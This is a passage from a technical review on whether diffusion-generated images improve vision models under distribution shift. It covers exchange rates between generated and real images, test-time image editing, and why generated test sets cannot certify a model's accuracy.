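The same classifier did slightly worse on changes that the prompts did not describe. Accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.5% on the new photos in ImageNet-V2, and from 40.6% to 39.4% on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. But accuracy on ObjectNet rose by about 5 points in the 100-class experiment, so the evidence on such changes is mixed.

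Real photos were still necessary. Training only on generated images gave 21.6% on sketches, less than training only on real photos. Fan and colleagues later reached 33.5% with 80 templates, probably in part because they used weaker guidance.

### Named, foreseeable and unforeseen conditions

A condition is named if the developer knows exactly what to expect, such as driving at night. Testing a method on night driving requires real, labelled night photos that were not used in training or tuning. The baselines should also have access to any data the generator is given. *Style Transfer with Diffusion Models for Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation* (2025) follows this rule. It generates 250 street scenes in the style of a single real photo of each condition, and one of its baselines adds those photos directly to the training set.

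Even when the target condition can be named, generating images of it may not help. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) reports that simply adding generated fog and rain to clear-day images did not significantly improve results on real fog and rain, and sometimes made them worse. The generated images looked varied but had similar features, and some showed physically impossible fog. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) is more encouraging. In its example of a runway at night, all the detectors trained with synthetic images found the runway, while the detector trained only on real images found nothing.

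A condition is foreseeable when the developer knows the kind of change but not the particular case. For example, the developer of a delivery robot may expect bad weather without thinking of hail. Researchers can test whether generated images help in such cases by generating images of several conditions and leaving out the condition they test on. When Yuan and colleagues did this with photos as the source data, the gain over the best conventional method disappeared.

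No one can list unforeseen conditions in advance, so a fair test needs someone outside the project to choose the conditions and photograph them after the training set is final. The photos should also be newer than the data used to train the generator, which rules out most public test sets. The test should include several conditions, because performance on one is weak evidence of performance on another.

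The generator may also lack a condition that the developer can name, as with the multi-spectral camouflage that Stein and colleagues asked for.

### Faults that nobody prompted for

Image faults such as blur and compression can partly stand in for unforeseen conditions, because developers rarely ask a generator for them. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared existing models trained only on generated images with models trained on real ones. The table shows two of the pairs. All figures are percentages except those in the last row, which are percentage points.

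| Measure | ViT-B, real | ViT-B, generated | CLIP, real | CLIP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.8 | 51.0 | 68.3 | 55.1 |
| Share of accuracy kept under image faults | 69.7 | 49.8 | 66.8 | 42.6 |
| Share kept under adversarial noise | 35.7 | 17.4 | 12.8 | 4.4 |
| Share kept in doubly unusual settings | 49.7 | 50.3 | 63.1 | 54.4 |
| Decisions based on shape, not texture | 34 | 56 | 47 | 58 |
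| Accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds | 7.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Adversarial noise consists of tiny changes calculated to mislead the model. A doubly unusual setting has two uncommon features, such as an odd place and odd weather.

The models trained on generated images relied more on shape than those trained on real photos, and they lost more accuracy to image faults and adversarial noise. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photos already contain blur, noise and compression, while generated ones are too clean. Although the background gap was smaller with generated images, the ViT-B trained on them was still less accurate on random backgrounds, scoring 71.6% compared with 79.6% for the one trained on real photos. The training recipes may also have differed, since the real baselines came from a public library.

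The prompts also affected these results. ViT-B trained on 16 million generated images kept 42% of its accuracy on one group of faults when the prompts were bare class names, and 54% when they were CLIP's 80 templates. Some of those templates describe blurry, pixelated or JPEG-damaged photos, which may explain the improvement. The model trained on real photos kept 65% on the same faults.

At 371 million images, CLIP trained on a mix of real and generated images kept 52% of its accuracy under those faults. It kept the same share when trained on real images alone, but 31% when trained on generated images alone. The model trained on the mix also based more of its decisions on shape than either of the other two.

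These models learned from images made by early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the sizes of the losses are dated. A developer using a newer generator can easily repeat the test by adding blur and noise to real test photos.

### How many generated images equal one real image?

An exchange rate puts a number on how well generated images replace real ones. It is the number of generated images that improve a model as much as one additional real image, and it comes from two accuracy curves:

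1. Train on the source data plus increasing numbers of real images, and record the accuracy each time.
2. Do the same with generated images, keeping the source data and the amount of training the same.
3. Pick a number of real images and read its accuracy from the first curve.
4. Find how many generated images reach that accuracy on the second curve, and divide by the number of real ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, published the figures needed for such a calculation. They started with 26,000 photos of 100 ImageNet classes. Adding 13,000 real photos gave an accuracy of 70.73%. Adding 13,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3 gave 69.65%, and adding 26,000 gave 72.31%. A straight line between the last two points gives the number of generated images that would match the real ones:

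$$13{,}000 + 13{,}000 \times \frac{70.73 - 69.65}{72.31 - 69.65} \approx 18{,}300$$

Dividing by 13,000 gives 1.4 generated images per real one. The same calculation for other starting points gives these rates:

| Photos at the start | Real photos added | Accuracy (%) | Generated images needed | Per real photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 3,250 | 37.13 | 4,000 | 1.2 |
| 6,500 | 6,500 | 43.21 | 8,800 | 1.4 |
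| 6,500 | 26,000 | 67.40 | more than 65,000 | more than 2.5 |
| 26,000 | 13,000 | 70.73 | 18,300 | 1.4 |
| 26,000 | 26,000 | 75.52 | 73,600 | 2.8 |

The rate gets worse as generated images have to replace more real ones. It also depends on how one interpolates between measured points that are far apart. For example, the 2.8 in the last row falls to 2.3 if one assumes that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of images.

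Starting from 6,500 real photos, Wang and colleagues measured 43.21% after adding 6,500 more real photos and 41.31% after adding 6,500 generated images. The formula they fitted to their curves wrongly makes generated images the better choice in this case, with 0.84 of them equivalent to one real photo. They offer the formulas as rough guidance, and reading the rate directly from the curves is safer.

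A generator trained from scratch on the source photos did much worse on ImageNet. Starting from 6,500 photos, adding 65,000 generated images helped less than adding 3,250 real ones, so it would take more than 20 generated images to replace each real one. On the simpler images of CIFAR-10 and blood cells, matching the benefit of doubling the real data took only about 1.6 to 2.5 generated images for each real image added.

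An average rate can hide how expensive the last replacements are. *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training* (2022) measured how many real and GAN-generated images together matched a detector trained on 2,727 real ones. The last two columns follow from its figures:

| Real images | Generated images | Generated per real image saved | Generated per further real image saved |
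|---|---|---|---|
| 1,392 | 1,391 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,043 | 4,174 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 933 | 8,402 | 4.7 | 38 |
| 840 | 15,964 | 8.5 | 81 |

Replacing the first half of the real images took about one generated image for each real one. Beyond that, the number of generated images needed per real image rose steeply. Small errors in the curves strongly affect the last column, but the trend is clear. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) similarly replaced real embryo images one for one, and every model it tested became significantly less accurate once more than 60% of the real images were replaced.

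When a model trains only on generated images, the result depends on the task. *Real-Fake* (2023) needed 6.5 times as many generated images as real photos to beat training on the real photos of ImageNet-100. On the full ImageNet, even its larger generated sets left accuracy 3.6 points below training on real photos.

A few real images are therefore worth a lot to a model that has none. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier for ten animal classes on 13,000 generated images, then added real photos:

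| Real photos added | With Stable Diffusion 2 images (%) | With Stable Diffusion 3 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.87 | 71.87 |
| 130 | 68.53 | 77.20 |
| 1,300 | 81.53 | 82.80 |
| 13,000 | 94.07 | 94.13 |

Adding 13 real photos per class raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The choice of generator and prompts changed accuracy by 12 points without real photos, but by almost nothing with 13,000.

### Rates for target data

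In all these experiments, the added real images resembled the test images. For new conditions, the first curve has to use real images from the target conditions. ALIA's comparison with added real photos from wildlife cameras doesn't meet this requirement, because those photos came from locations outside the test.

Sakaridis and colleagues measured how one network, DeepLabv2, improved on ACDC with more labelled target images. It scored 47.1 with 100 images and 49.3 with 200. If 1,000 generated images raised the same network's score to 48.2, they would help as much as about 150 labelled ones, or roughly 7 generated images for each labelled image.

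More generated images are not always better, though. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, analysed the best number to add in kernel regression, a classical method of fitting smooth functions. For N real examples, the best number of generated ones grows as

$$M^* \propto N^{(12r+1)/(16r+1)}, \qquad r \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where r describes how smooth the functions are. The exponent always lies between 0.75 and 0.78, so ten times as many real examples call for only about six times as many generated ones. This assumes real data from the test conditions. Shidani and colleagues extend their theory to generated target data mixed with real source data, and conclude that a careful blend can reduce the effect of a shift. The best blend then depends on how closely the generated images match the target, which a developer without target images can't measure.

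### Translating the test image instead

Predicting every target condition is hard, but the developer already knows the source conditions. Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025), in *Test-Time Modification*, therefore leave the downstream model alone and edit each test image to look like its training data:

1. GPT-5 writes one editing instruction for the whole task, such as turning a street scene into a bright, dry day without moving any objects.
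2. An image editor applies the instruction to each new image.
3. The unchanged downstream model processes the edited image.
4. For segmentation, the program averages the predictions for the edited and original images.

They tested five segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. The table gives their average mIoU:

| Test images | Unedited | Flux.1 Kontext Max | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
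| ACDC | 50.4 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| Dark Zurich, night | 28.6 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| BDD100K, night | 29.7 | 43.1 | 44.3 |
| BDD100K, varied conditions | 51.8 | 54.2 | 51.7 |

The gains were largest at night and for weaker networks. On ACDC, Qwen's edits raised the weakest network from 42.0 to 58.3 and the strongest from 60.5 to 66.4. On BDD100K as a whole, where the change from German to American streets matters more, Qwen's edits did not raise scores on average and lowered the strongest network's score by 3 points.

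The baselines in these figures also vary widely. A network with the MiT-B5 encoder scored 57.1 on ACDC before any editing, while Qian and colleagues reported 44.6 for ordinary training with MiT-B5. The training or the test split may differ, but either way, it is much easier to improve on the lower score.

In some cases, editing helped only when combined with averaging. With Flux's edits alone, the strongest network scored 60.6 on ACDC, almost the same as without editing, and averaging raised this to 64.3. The editor can remove or invent objects, and averaging with the original image limits the damage. In one example, an instruction written without enough guidance made the editor delete a car from the road.

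Editing with Flux also raised a detector's mAP at night from 10.2 to 31.8. On ImageNet-R, editing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.1% to 60.8%, compared with 46.8% for the best augmentation during training. However, the editor has to represent what a drawing shows to turn a cartoon dog into a realistic one, so much of the recognition may take place in the editor.

Jadon and colleagues argue that editing images reduces uncertainty that no amount of training data could remove, such as what lies in a dark part of the image. But the edited image can't contain more information about the scene than the original did. The editor fills the dark area with what is usually there. This raises average accuracy, but the editor may leave out an unusual obstacle.

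Each test image takes time to edit. Qwen-Image-Edit took 90.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor. Flux.2 Klein 4B, a much smaller model, worked about as well and took 2 seconds on the A100 and 0.4 seconds on a newer B200. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in 2 seconds and almost 6 metres in 0.4 seconds. At 2 seconds per image, making a thousand training images takes about half an hour and is done once, while editing a million test images takes 23 days.

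With this method, developers still have to predict the target conditions to some extent. The instructions to GPT-5 listed expected problems such as weather and lighting, and the editor has to be able to remove whatever is unusual in the image. But the method avoids retraining, which makes it attractive when a developer can't change the downstream model.

### Why generated test images cannot certify a model

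If real target images are unavailable for training, they are probably scarce for testing too, and it is tempting to generate the test set as well. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a careful test of this kind. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, including snow, fog and cartoon style, they trained a LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion. Multiplying the adapter's weights by a scale s makes the change gradually stronger:

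$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

They filtered out images that no longer showed the right class. In a check of 300 remaining images, people found only three wrong ones.

Dünkel and colleagues then compared generated weather with real weather, using ten classes from the OOD-CV dataset. A ResNet-50 was about 95% accurate on generated snow, rain and fog up to a scale of 1.5, but its reported accuracy on the 500 real weather photos was 68.4%. A developer who required 90% accuracy and tested only on these generated images would have approved a classifier that missed the requirement on real photos.

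Part of the difference is that the generated weather was mild. In a separate check of the benchmark, the change was clearly visible in only 49% of images at a scale of 1.5, and in 84% at 2.5. Dünkel and colleagues also point out that the real photos differ in quality, size and noise, so weather doesn't explain the whole drop. These other differences make it harder to measure the effect of snow alone, but a test meant to predict performance in use should include them because they also occur in deployment.

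Better filtering can't solve this. As with generated training images, low error on generated test images guarantees low error on real ones only if the two distributions are close, and checking whether they are close requires real images of the target. If both accuracies are for the same classifier, the total variation distance between the two distributions was at least about 0.27 in this case.

The problem is worse if the same generator supplies both the training and the test images. When Bansal and Grover added generated ImageNet images to a ResNeXt-101's training set, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 89.0% on new generated images, but only from 79.3% to 80.4% on real photos. The generated test also favoured CLIP, whose text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion. CLIP scored 71.9% on that test and a ViT-L scored 66.2%, although the ViT-L was 20 points better on real photos.

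Generated tests are more useful for finding weaknesses. Dünkel and colleagues compared more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could depend on how strongly a given change was applied, which a test at a single strength would miss. If a classifier fails on a generated image that clearly shows the right class, a developer can look for that specific weakness in real photos.

Confirming a model's performance takes fewer real images than training it does, but more than a handful. OOD-CV has 24 photos identified as fog, and the listed accuracy of 62.5% on them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 81%. A developer needs about 320 independent, labelled photos of the condition to estimate an accuracy near 70% to within 5 points.
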